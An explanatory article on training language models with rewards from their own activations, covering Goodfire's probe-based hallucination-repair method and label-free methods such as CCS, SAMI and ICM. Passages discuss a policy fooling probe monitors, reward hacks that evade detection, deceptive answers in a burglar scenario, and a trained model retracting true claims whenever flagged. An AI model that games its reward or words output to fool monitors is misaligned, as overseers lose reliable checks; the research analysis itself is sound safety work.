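The frozen Gemma scores legibility and substantiveness as an ordinary LLM judge, reading the text and answering yes or no. A repair is legible if it is readable and coherent, and substantive if it stays on topic and identifies the specific error. Both scores are 0 or 1, so a vague repair receives a reward of 0, however high its probe score. An unreadable repair receives −0.2, and maintaining the claim receives 0.

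Because retractions are easier than corrections, the policy could have earned a good score by retracting everything. The researchers discouraged this by subtracting an amount λ from the retraction probe's score and multiplying the result by 0.65. They adjusted λ at every step:

λ_new = λ + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 70% of the valid repairs in a step are retractions, λ rises by 0.06, and it keeps rising while the share stays above 40%. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a flagged claim receives four repairs instead of 32. A correction with a probe score of 0.6 earns 0.6. A retraction with a probe score of 0.9 earns (0.9 − 0.1) · 0.65, or 0.52. A vague correction earns 0, and an unreadable one earns −0.2. The average reward is 0.23, so the update makes the two repairs above it more likely and the two below it less likely.

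The policy did learn retraction, the easier behavior, first. After 60 steps, it successfully retracted about half of the hallucinations the monitor caught, up from 13%, but successfully corrected fewer than 3%. By step 96, retractions had fallen to 21% and corrections had risen to 10%, presumably because λ had grown.

The researchers also applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02. Every 192 steps, they replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy. The 360-step run included one such replacement, so under the theory of repeated training rounds described earlier, the penalty's effective weight was only about half of 0.02.

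### Where the 58% comes from

At test time, the probes read the policy's own activations as it writes. When they flag a claim, the policy adds a repair directly after it, then continues the answer. In one answer, the policy cited an invented 2018 paper in *Advanced Materials*, then added that it wasn't familiar with the paper and that the reader should check the citation. The evaluation counts a hallucination as removed if the repair corrects or retracts it, even though the false claim stays in the text.

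On a test set of 999 questions, the untrained model made about 17.5 unsupported claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8 when its answers contained no repairs. With repairs inserted, the trained model made 9.6, because the repairs affect what it writes next. Successful repairs fixed another 3.1. But the model also altered 0.9 correct claims per answer that the monitor had flagged by mistake, which count as new errors in the evaluation. That leaves 7.4 unsupported claims per answer, 58% fewer than the untrained model made.

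The paper's formulas, applied to its full results and averaged over three runs, give the following reductions in percentage points:

| Set-up | Model's own writing | Effect of inserted repairs on later text | Repairs, minus damage to correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, repairs not inserted | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Untrained, repairs inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained, repairs not inserted | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
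| Trained, repairs inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Trained, best of 32 repairs inserted | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

In the last row, the policy writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim. The system picks the action that most of the repairs use, then inserts the repair of that type with the highest probe score.

The untrained model with the same monitor already reaches 31%, more than half of the headline figure. Training adds about 25 points, whether or not the repairs are inserted, and choosing the best of 32 adds just over one point. In Goodfire's blog post on the work, Prasad and colleagues put the effect of inserting the untrained model's repairs at 24.9 points, slightly below the table's figure. They suggest that the effect is so large because an early correction stops later claims from building on the error, and because the model may become more careful in general when it sees its own corrections.

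Without the monitor, a user would get only the 10 points that come from the model's own writing. Those points are a side effect, since the reward scored only the repairs, not the original answers. The trained and untrained models both averaged between 63 and 64 claims per answer, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

Training also had a drawback, which was that the model almost never stood by a correct claim when the monitor wrongly flagged it. The untrained model did so between 29% and 44% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% for the trained model. This happened because the model was never rewarded for maintaining a claim. It learned to treat every flag as justified, so the claims it treats as false depend on the classification probe. With a less precise monitor, the trained model would retract more true statements.

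With repairs inserted, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were real hallucinations (its precision), but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations (its recall). Out of every 100 hallucinations left in the trained model's answers, the monitor missed 44. Of the 56 it caught, the policy corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. Without repairs inserted, precision was 88% and recall was 61%.

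Some of the successful corrections also just replace an invented detail with a less informative general statement. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, an answer about blood loss invented a traffic accident at a particular highway exit, and the correction replaced the accident with a general list of causes. Another correction replaced a made-up 2010 study with the remark that numerous studies support the point. Gemini graded both as fixed. Both corrections are true, but a reader who wanted a source still doesn't have one.

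About 3% of the answers with inserted repairs went badly wrong because an incorrect repair contradicted the premise of the question. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real legal case, the policy corrected a detail, later wrote that it knew of no such case, and then alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written. The researchers expect that a more capable model and training with inserted repairs would solve this.

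Gemma was also fine-tuned directly on the data used to fit the correction and retraction probes. With the monitor and inserted repairs, the fine-tuned model hallucinated 39.4% less in a single run, but its own writing was no more accurate than before. Reinforcement learning worked considerably better with the same labels. One likely reason is that the probes could grade nearly 12 million new repairs during training, while fine-tuning reused a fixed set.

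### Cost, and a comparison with written judgements

Over the first 300 steps, the reward required 9.8 million verdicts. Gemini's web search cost $35 per thousand requests, so Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the judge would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. Computing the probe-based reward took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't account for Gemini's more accurate verdicts, which might have reduced the number of samples needed.

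It also leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked about five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. If each batch and each repair took one search request, the labels cost roughly $58,000 at the same price. A single training run would cost a little under a fifth as much as using Gemini throughout. The ninetyfold saving applies only to later runs that reuse the probes.

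A developer could also avoid Gemini's fees by having Gemma judge its own repairs in writing. To compare this with the probes, the researchers sampled 256 repairs per flagged claim from the untrained model and had each method pick one. A random repair succeeds about 17% of the time. Picking by Gemma's written scores, from 1 to 10, raised this to 22%, and picking by the probes raised it to 34%. The paper's text puts the gap between the two methods at nearly 15 points, but its results table implies just under 13.

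In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy with Gemma's written scores as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more than before. They blame Gemma's poor ability to tell good repairs from bad ones. They did not repeat the experiment with the final method because it was too expensive.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the repairs, which Gemma can't put into words when asked. The results are consistent with this, but the comparison favours the probes because the researchers fitted them to more than 600,000 graded repairs and gave the written judge only instructions. Fine-tuning Gemma as a judge on the same labels would show how much of the gap comes from reading activations and how much from having the labels.

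### Effects on other abilities

The researchers ran both models, without the monitor, on ten standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| ARC-Easy | easier school science | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | resolving pronouns | 76.6 | 76.6 |
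| BBH | mixed reasoning | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | exams in many subjects | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 |

Nine of the ten scores moved by a point or less. MMLU fell by two points, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the test has about 14,000 questions. The model may have lost some knowledge, or it may only have phrased more of its answers in ways the scoring software failed to recognise.

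Several of the other scores are hard to interpret because the test set-up underestimates the original model. Google reports that it scores 83.8 on MATH and 85.7 on BBH, but the researchers measured only 23.3 and 55.4. They suggest that differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring may explain the gap. A set-up that misses most of the model's correct answers could also miss a decline in its ability. On MMLU, the original model's measured score was close to Google's 71.9, so the two-point fall is among the more trustworthy results in the table.

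Gemini also compared the two models' long answers without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model's in 508 of 999 cases. This is good evidence against a large loss of quality that Gemini can recognise. On the original model's answers, training changed token probabilities more within unsupported claims than within supported ones, with an average KL divergence per token of 0.0166 compared with 0.0127. This is the desired pattern, although the difference is small relative to the variation between answers.

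### Whether the policy evaded the probes

Training can cause representation drift, a change in how a model encodes a concept. The frozen copy protected the reward from this drift, but a developer who later runs the same probe on the trained model could still get wrong readings.

Prasad and colleagues tested for this by using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 repairs, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained policy's own. The chosen repairs corrected 22.7% of the caught hallucinations and retracted 32.7% with the frozen copy's activations, compared with 22.9% and 32.4% with the policy's. The probes therefore seem to rank repairs equally well with either model's activations, so a developer doesn't have to keep both models in memory at test time.

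But the test could show only a small difference. Choosing the best of 32 raised the total success rate from 17% to 31% for the untrained model, and only from 52% to 55% for the trained model. If good probes can add only three points, somewhat damaged probes can't do much worse. The test also depends only on the order of the scores, so the probes could have lost their calibration without affecting the result.

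As a second check, the monitor caught 62% of the untrained model's hallucinations and 61% of the trained model's when repairs were not inserted. With repairs inserted, it caught 62% and 56%. The six-point fall could mean that the probes work less well on the trained model, or that training removed more of the hallucinations that are easy to detect. Training never rewarded the model for avoiding the monitor's flags, so the model had no particular incentive to evade it.

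The policy could also have learned to word its repairs in ways that fool the probes. Comparing activations can't detect this, because the frozen copy processes the same misleading text. But Gemini's verdicts improved along with the reward. Without best-of-32 selection, the share of caught hallucinations that Gemini judged successfully repaired rose from 17% to 52%. The verdicts should not have improved this much if the policy had mainly learned to fool the probes.

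In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two leaders of Goodfire, chief scientist Tom McGrath says the team never saw the policy subvert the probe signal, and that when they trained for longer, the model became incoherent first. He also argues that a policy couldn't plausibly fool both the probes and Gemini's check, because it would have to predict what a smarter model would find by searching the web.

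McGrath's argument works for mistakes that only the probes make, but not for Gemini's own mistakes, which the probes may have learned from its labels and which Gemini could repeat when it evaluated the result. The policy could find such a mistake by trial and error without predicting anything about Gemini. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, with their own web searches, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini. Using a different grader for the final evaluation would have made the test stronger.

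RLFR therefore made LLM judging much cheaper but did not remove it. Gemma still judged legibility and substantiveness in writing. A probe's output is more precisely described as a prediction of Gemini's verdict from Gemma's activations than as the model's belief about a claim, which is what Prasad and colleagues call it.

The task also made honesty easy to learn. The policy can respond to any flag by admitting that it isn't sure, and a good retraction earned a reward of up to about 0.62, compared with at most 0.95 for a correction. Successful retractions were already common before training, so training only had to make them more frequent. In the earlier programming example, training favored undetected hacks when they earned much more than honest solutions. Here the honest option earned a substantial reward, so a policy had less to gain from fooling the probe.

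Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change the outcome. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he wouldn't currently recommend such techniques for making a model less deceptive. McGrath wouldn't use them on a frontier model until serious auditing exercises had shown that the training doesn't make it harder for people to find a model's problems through interpretability.

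### Other rewards built from internals

Goodfire has since reproduced RLFR on Silico, its model-development platform. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as including an agent that plans and runs experiments, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* lists Silico's price as $1,000 a month. The reproduction suggests that the method doesn't depend on one team's hand-tuned code, but it isn't an independent replication, because Goodfire invented RLFR and sells the platform.

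Another team's paper, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), uses the same basic design to train a model to write practice tasks for other models. The researchers first measured how useful each task in a pool was, then fitted a probe to predict usefulness from a frozen model's activations. During training, the probe's score ranks the tasks that pass a validity check.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* also points out that a probe can have a high AUC on held-out data but give nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes. The policy learns almost nothing from such a probe, because the update depends on differences in score between rollouts. RLFR's probes may have been approaching this point by the end of training, since using them to choose among the trained policy's repairs added little.

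Internals can also supplement a reward that is already reliable. A LessWrong post, *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, combines a reward for correct answers with scores from sparse autoencoder features at every token. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 64% to 83%, though the gain includes whatever the correctness reward would have achieved alone. Using the same features to score each answer as a whole reached 76%. Scoring individual tokens, which shows which parts of an answer to reinforce, therefore added seven points.

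An accurate probe can still make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A simple linear probe on the trained model identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. They replicated the study on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and attribute the outcome to the design of the reinforcement learning. Both models are much smaller than Gemma-3-12B, and the game is very different from open-ended writing. Still, based on accuracy alone, one would have expected the probe to work at least as well as those in RLFR.

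## Experiments in training without human or model graders

RLFR trained its probes on Gemini's verdicts, so an outside model still determined what counted as a hallucination. Self-supervised alignment would take the training signal from the model being trained. Researchers use phrases like this for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that nobody labels individual examples. A stronger claim is that no person or separate model grades anything, including the data for fitting a probe or reward model. The strongest is that nobody specifies what the model should learn, so its own concepts determine which behaviour training reinforces. Experiments support training without labels on some tasks, and a few also used no outside grader during training, but people chose the target in all of them.

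In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed using a model's activations to find out what it knows, rather than to train it. They concluded that "an external source of ground truth may not actually be necessary", because a model may already have its own representation of truth. A commenter in *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard*, an Alignment Forum discussion, goes further and considers training against deceptive behaviour with a loss term based on the model's own notion of deception. The commenter compares this to building people's preferences about their own preferences into training, and writes that the analogy "makes me significantly more optimistic about interpretability inside the training loop". The comment also describes a circularity, in which a change in the model's understanding of people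 changes its notion of deception and therefore the loss, which changes its understanding of people again.

A signal from internals can still depend on an answer key. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1% of the numbers in a layer's hidden state are enough to estimate whether a model will solve a problem. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single layer cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. The researchers located these numbers by fitting a probe to whether the final answers were correct. They used the signals to predict confidence and guide a search over reasoning steps, not to train the model.

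### Signals from activations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that Burns and colleagues introduced, fits a truth probe without labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but nobody has to know which. The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations at the last token. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word. A probe of the usual form, σ(w · h + b), then gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. The researchers choose w and b to minimise the average of

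L = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min( p⁺, p⁻ )²

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of the two should be close to 0. Some example values show why the method needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
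| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to everything, and without the consistency term, it could do so by giving 0 to everything. The top two rows have the same loss but opposite answers to the question.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with six models, and left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%. When prompts began with a series of wrong answers, the direct accuracy of UnifiedQA, the most affected model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations still carried the right answers when the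 model's output had become less reliable, as a developer would want from a truth signal. But CCS leaves the model's weights unchanged, so these results don't show how well the probe would work as a reward.

Self-other overlap fine-tuning does change the weights. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, reason that deceiving someone requires a model to represent itself and the other party differently. They write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they concern the model or another person, and fine-tune the model to reduce the mean squared difference between its activations on the two:

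L = mean of ( h_self − h_other )²

The loss is the mean squared difference between a layer's activations on two prompts. If a layer had only two activations, with values of 2 and 1 on one prompt and 1 and −1 on the other, the loss would be (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. In the main test, a burglar asks the model which room to search, and the model can protect an expensive object by naming the wrong one. Training reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% for a model with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% for a model with 78 billion.

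This is direct pressure, yet the model's behaviour changed too. One reason may be that the loss targets a difference that the deceptive answer may need, rather than a detector's score. It is harder to judge whether the model became more honest. A model that has partly stopped distinguishing its own aims from a burglar's would also name the right room. It might also perform worse on tasks that depend on that distinction, such as recognising that a user is mistaken.

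*A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity, 2025) proposes computing a reward from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while it writes. The method scores each candidate response by how much of the prompt the model attends to, how focused the attention is and how coherent it is. These scores replace human feedback, so training needs no outside grader. The reward measures relevance at best, because a response can draw on every word of the prompt and still be false or harmful.

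### Finding the wrong concept

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. This counts against Burns and colleagues' argument that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. In both cases the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe has only learned to recognise mentions of animals.

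Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem shows how to convert an imperfect probe into a classifier for any other property without changing the loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the proof replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This reverses the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so the consistency term, which is the square of that sum, stays the same. The confidence term in the original loss does change, so they use a symmetrical version that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

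The theorems don't prove that CCS will find such a probe. A linear probe can only detect properties that the activations represent along some direction, and the network may not represent an arbitrary property that way. If several properties are represented this way, the one CCS finds depends on how prominent each is in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They took film reviews, on which CCS normally classifies sentiment well, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods, one that looks for the main direction of variation and one that looks for two clusters,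 made the same mistake.

Another experiment used opinions, which, unlike random nouns at the end of a text, do appear in real datasets. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and gave a randomly chosen verdict from her on each review. The probes predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the researchers got an equally clear result only by repeating the opinion several times in increasingly strong terms. In a topic-classification task, every prompt described Alice's position in the same general terms, yet almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts about companies.

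Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to persist in more sophisticated methods, because a language model can represent what many different people believe, and each set of beliefs is internally consistent. For alignment, the most troublesome alternative to truth is probably what a human grader would believe. Those beliefs match the truth on almost every question that people can check and differ from it where people are wrong, which is where a signal without human grades would be most useful.

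*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix to the CCS step that removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". It describes that step as deleting the most salient feature, after which CCS finds the next most salient one, whether or not it is truth. The fix sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracts each cluster's own average. If one cluster contains the prompts with "Banana" and the other those with "Shed", this removes the difference between the two words. The method works only when the distracting feature forms clusters and truth doesn't.

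### Signals from text and probabilities

Most experiments in self-supervised alignment do not use the model's activations. Mutual information, mutual predictability and confidence rewards all use the probabilities that the model assigns to text. These methods are not interpretability-based, but they are relevant because they have produced the best results and share with interpretability-based methods the problem of finding the intended concept.

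Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained models to follow written principles without preference labels. In their method, SAMI, a language model writes a set of principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into short constitutions. The model under training answers each query under several constitutions. Training then makes each answer more probable under its own constitution than under the others. For an answer y to query x under constitution c₁, the core of the score is

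log [ π(y | x, c₁) / average over c of π(y | x, c) ]

A matching term compares different answers under the same constitution. The average of these scores is a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose there are two constitutions and an answer is four times as probable under its own as under the other. The ratio of its probability under its own constitution to its average probability under both is 4/2.5, or 1.6, and the score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.47. An answer that is equally probable under both scores 0, and the maximum score with two constitutions is log 2, about 0.69.

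The score rises whenever an answer makes its constitution easier to identify, so a model could also raise it by repeating words that appear often in the constitution. Fränken and colleagues warn that training too hard on the objective produces gibberish, and they used few updates in the early rounds to prevent this.

After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B beat its untrained version in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness queries and 77% on harmlessness queries. When asked how to pick a lock, the untrained model listed the tools, while the trained model recommended a locksmith. Against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, the win rates were 54% and 57%. Each set had 250 queries, so the 54% could be due to chance. The method also worked on a larger model when a weaker one wrote the principles, with a win rate of 65% on summaries. Llama 3 70B had win rates of up to 67% on principles that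 weren't in the training set.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) generates labels instead of answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic to fine-tune a pretrained model on its own judgements. The method searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can infer each label from all the others, and that contains few logical contradictions. The score of a set is

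U = α · Σ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples ) − I

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, I counts the contradictions, and α usually starts at 50. Take two arithmetic problems with two proposed answers each: 5 + 3 = 8, 5 + 3 = 7, 6 × 2 = 12 and 6 × 2 = 14. If we label them true, false, true, false, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, for a score of 50 · 4 · ln 0.9, or −21.1. Swapping the labels on one problem destroys the pattern. If the probabilities fall to 0.5, the score is −138.6.

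Labelling everything true is an even simpler pattern. If the model then gives each label a probability of 0.95, predictability contributes −10.3. Each problem has two contradictory answers, and the formula counts each contradiction in both orders, so I is 4. The total is −14.3, which is better than the correct set's score even though these labels are useless. Wen and colleagues ran into this difficulty in practice, which is why their search repairs contradictions directly as well as penalising them.

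The search begins with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, usually one that could contradict an existing label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then checks for contradictions and, for each contradictory pair, tries every consistent combination of labels to find one that improves the score. If the score of the whole set rises, the new labels stay. If it falls by Δ, they stay with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A drop of 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some lower scores lets the search escape from early mistakes. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

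The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources, with CCS probes for comparison:

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (judging maths solutions) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA (judging claims) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca (choosing the better answer) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
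| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

On Alpaca, ICM beat the supervised figure, which comes from single human annotations. The gender task stands in for problems on which a model outperforms its supervisors, because five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. ICM and CCS differ widely in their results, but they also differ in training, since ICM fine-tuned the whole model and CCS fitted only one linear probe to it.

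Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a chat assistant. In the first version, they used ICM to label pairs of answers from Anthropic's production data, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant. This assistant won 60% of comparisons with one whose reward model was trained on human labels. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much longer training, won 92% against the human-label assistant, so both experimental assistants were far from a finished product. In a later version with Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant trained without human labels only matched its human-label counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

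The reward models' own scores are less encouraging. With about 5,000 examples of each, ICM labels worked slightly better than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference came mainly from two hard test sets, on which only the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels did clearly better than chance. Wen and colleagues still expect methods like ICM to overtake human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. Their gender experiment supports this for one narrow task, but the Sonnet result shows that a stronger model can also make better use of good human labels.

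Confidence rewards are simpler. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for answers during which its next-token probabilities are far from uniform, and report that this matched training with an answer key on mathematics benchmarks. The KL-penalised objective from earlier shows what a reward of this kind can do. Let the reward be log π₀(y), the starting model's own log-probability of the answer. The optimum becomes

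π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( log π₀(y) / β ) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Setting β to 0.5 cubes every probability and rescales the results. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% would then give them 92.7% and 7.3% of the time. Accuracy rises by almost 23 points if the 70% answer is correct and falls by as much if it is wrong. If the reward is instead the changing policy's log-probability, and β is below 1, the optimal policy gives the most probable answer every time. Confidence rewards can therefore improve a model that is usually right but inconsistent, but they reinforce its errors where its most probable answer is wrong.

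Wen and colleagues note that these studies mostly train Qwen models on mathematics and coding. They also cite evidence that even random rewards improve Qwen's benchmark scores, apparently because its pretraining data included benchmark material. A gain on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the reward was informative.

A model can also judge its own answers in writing and be trained on those judgments. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that different ways of eliciting a preference from the same model often give inconsistent results, so a developer who wants to use the model's own preferences has to choose which method to rely on. The "internal" reward models in the title include the model acting as an LLM judge, so the term doesn't imply reading activations.

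### Tests of where the signal fails

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar's objection because it requires more than logical consistency. But labels that copied Alice's verdicts would also be easy to predict from one another. To show the method's limits, Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The task description asked only for the better poem and didn't mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance.

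In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM mattered. They left out the search for mutual predictability and kept steps that take less compute, such as removing contradictions and feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples. Together, these steps closed 83–100% of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many correct examples, and 91–99% with fine-tuning. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled ones. In these cases the model mainly needed to see the format of the task. A probe based on mutual predictability also performed about as well as CCS, which suggests that ICM's lead over CCS comes more from fine-tuning than from a better criterion for truth.

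The simple methods no longer matched training on correct labels when the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Training on correct labels then raised accuracy by roughly ten points, presumably because the model was learning something new. Most of the label-free methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. The collapse happened when the model relabelled the examples during training, so that it trained on its own errors in the next round. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse but didn't produce the gains seen with correct labels.

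Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's labelling with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy climbed to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak requires the labels the method is supposed to replace.

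Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods on data that more closely resembles difficult real cases. They didn't test ICM, but they did test feeding predictions back as examples, which needs less compute. When they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, so the loss seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model.

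Stating the desired concept in the prompt often didn't help. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The exception combined many directions of variation in the activations, weighting them by agreement or by performance on an easier labelled task. But it failed a similar test in which the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit and the comments also varied in toxicity. The researchers tried the cluster-based repair of CCS in a smaller set of tests, and it didn't change their overall conclusion.

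Safety monitoring must also detect rare events. Canavan and colleagues had the methods rank computer commands by how likely they were to be malicious, after exposure to data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method that relied on the unlabelled data exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A probe fitted to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, an apparently unrelated task, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. A few easy labels from another task can thus be more useful than a large amount of unlabelled data from the task itself, at least for a capable model.

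In the last test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the value judgements middling scores, but the label-free methods were about as confident on them as on the maths. In their blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues add that feeding predictions back as examples led the model to classify all the politically liberal answers as correct. An assistant trained on those labels would learn a political position that nobody had chosen, and the labels would look coherent by every measure the method uses.

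### What people still decide

None of these methods removed human judgement. They moved it from grading individual examples to setting up the method and checking the result:

| Method | What people supplied | How they judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | questions, contrast pairs, prompt wording | benchmark labels |
| Self-other overlap | paired prompts about the model and others | scenarios that invite deception |
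| SAMI | a request for particular kinds of principle | GPT-4 as judge |
| ICM | task description, rules for contradictions | benchmark labels, a production reward model |
| Confidence rewards | a set of problems | answer keys |

The CCS loss is the same for a probe and for one that gives the opposite answers, so a developer must also choose between the two. Burns and colleagues used labels to score both versions and kept the more accurate one. They describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and", but didn't use it in their main results. The choice takes only one bit of supervision, but a developer who got it wrong would reward false statements instead of true ones.

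ICM's test on TruthfulQA appears to have used more than one bit of information about the correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues found that its rule for contradictions depended on the answer key. Two responses to the same question had to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and all of the proposed responses are false, so the search had to label them all true or all false. Because the responses contradict one another, the model could easily reject "all true" without knowing anything about the individual cities. Part of ICM's 90.9% may come from this leak.

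Claude Opus or an instruction-tuned Mistral wrote SAMI's principles, and both models had already been trained to be helpful. GPT-4 then judged whether the answers followed the principles. Because the LLM judge was used only for evaluation, its known biases can't distort SAMI's training directly, but they can distort the evidence that it worked. Fränken and colleagues corrected their dialogue results for one such bias, a preference for longer answers. The 60% win rate of Anthropic's assistant has a similar limitation, since the judge was the reward model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training.

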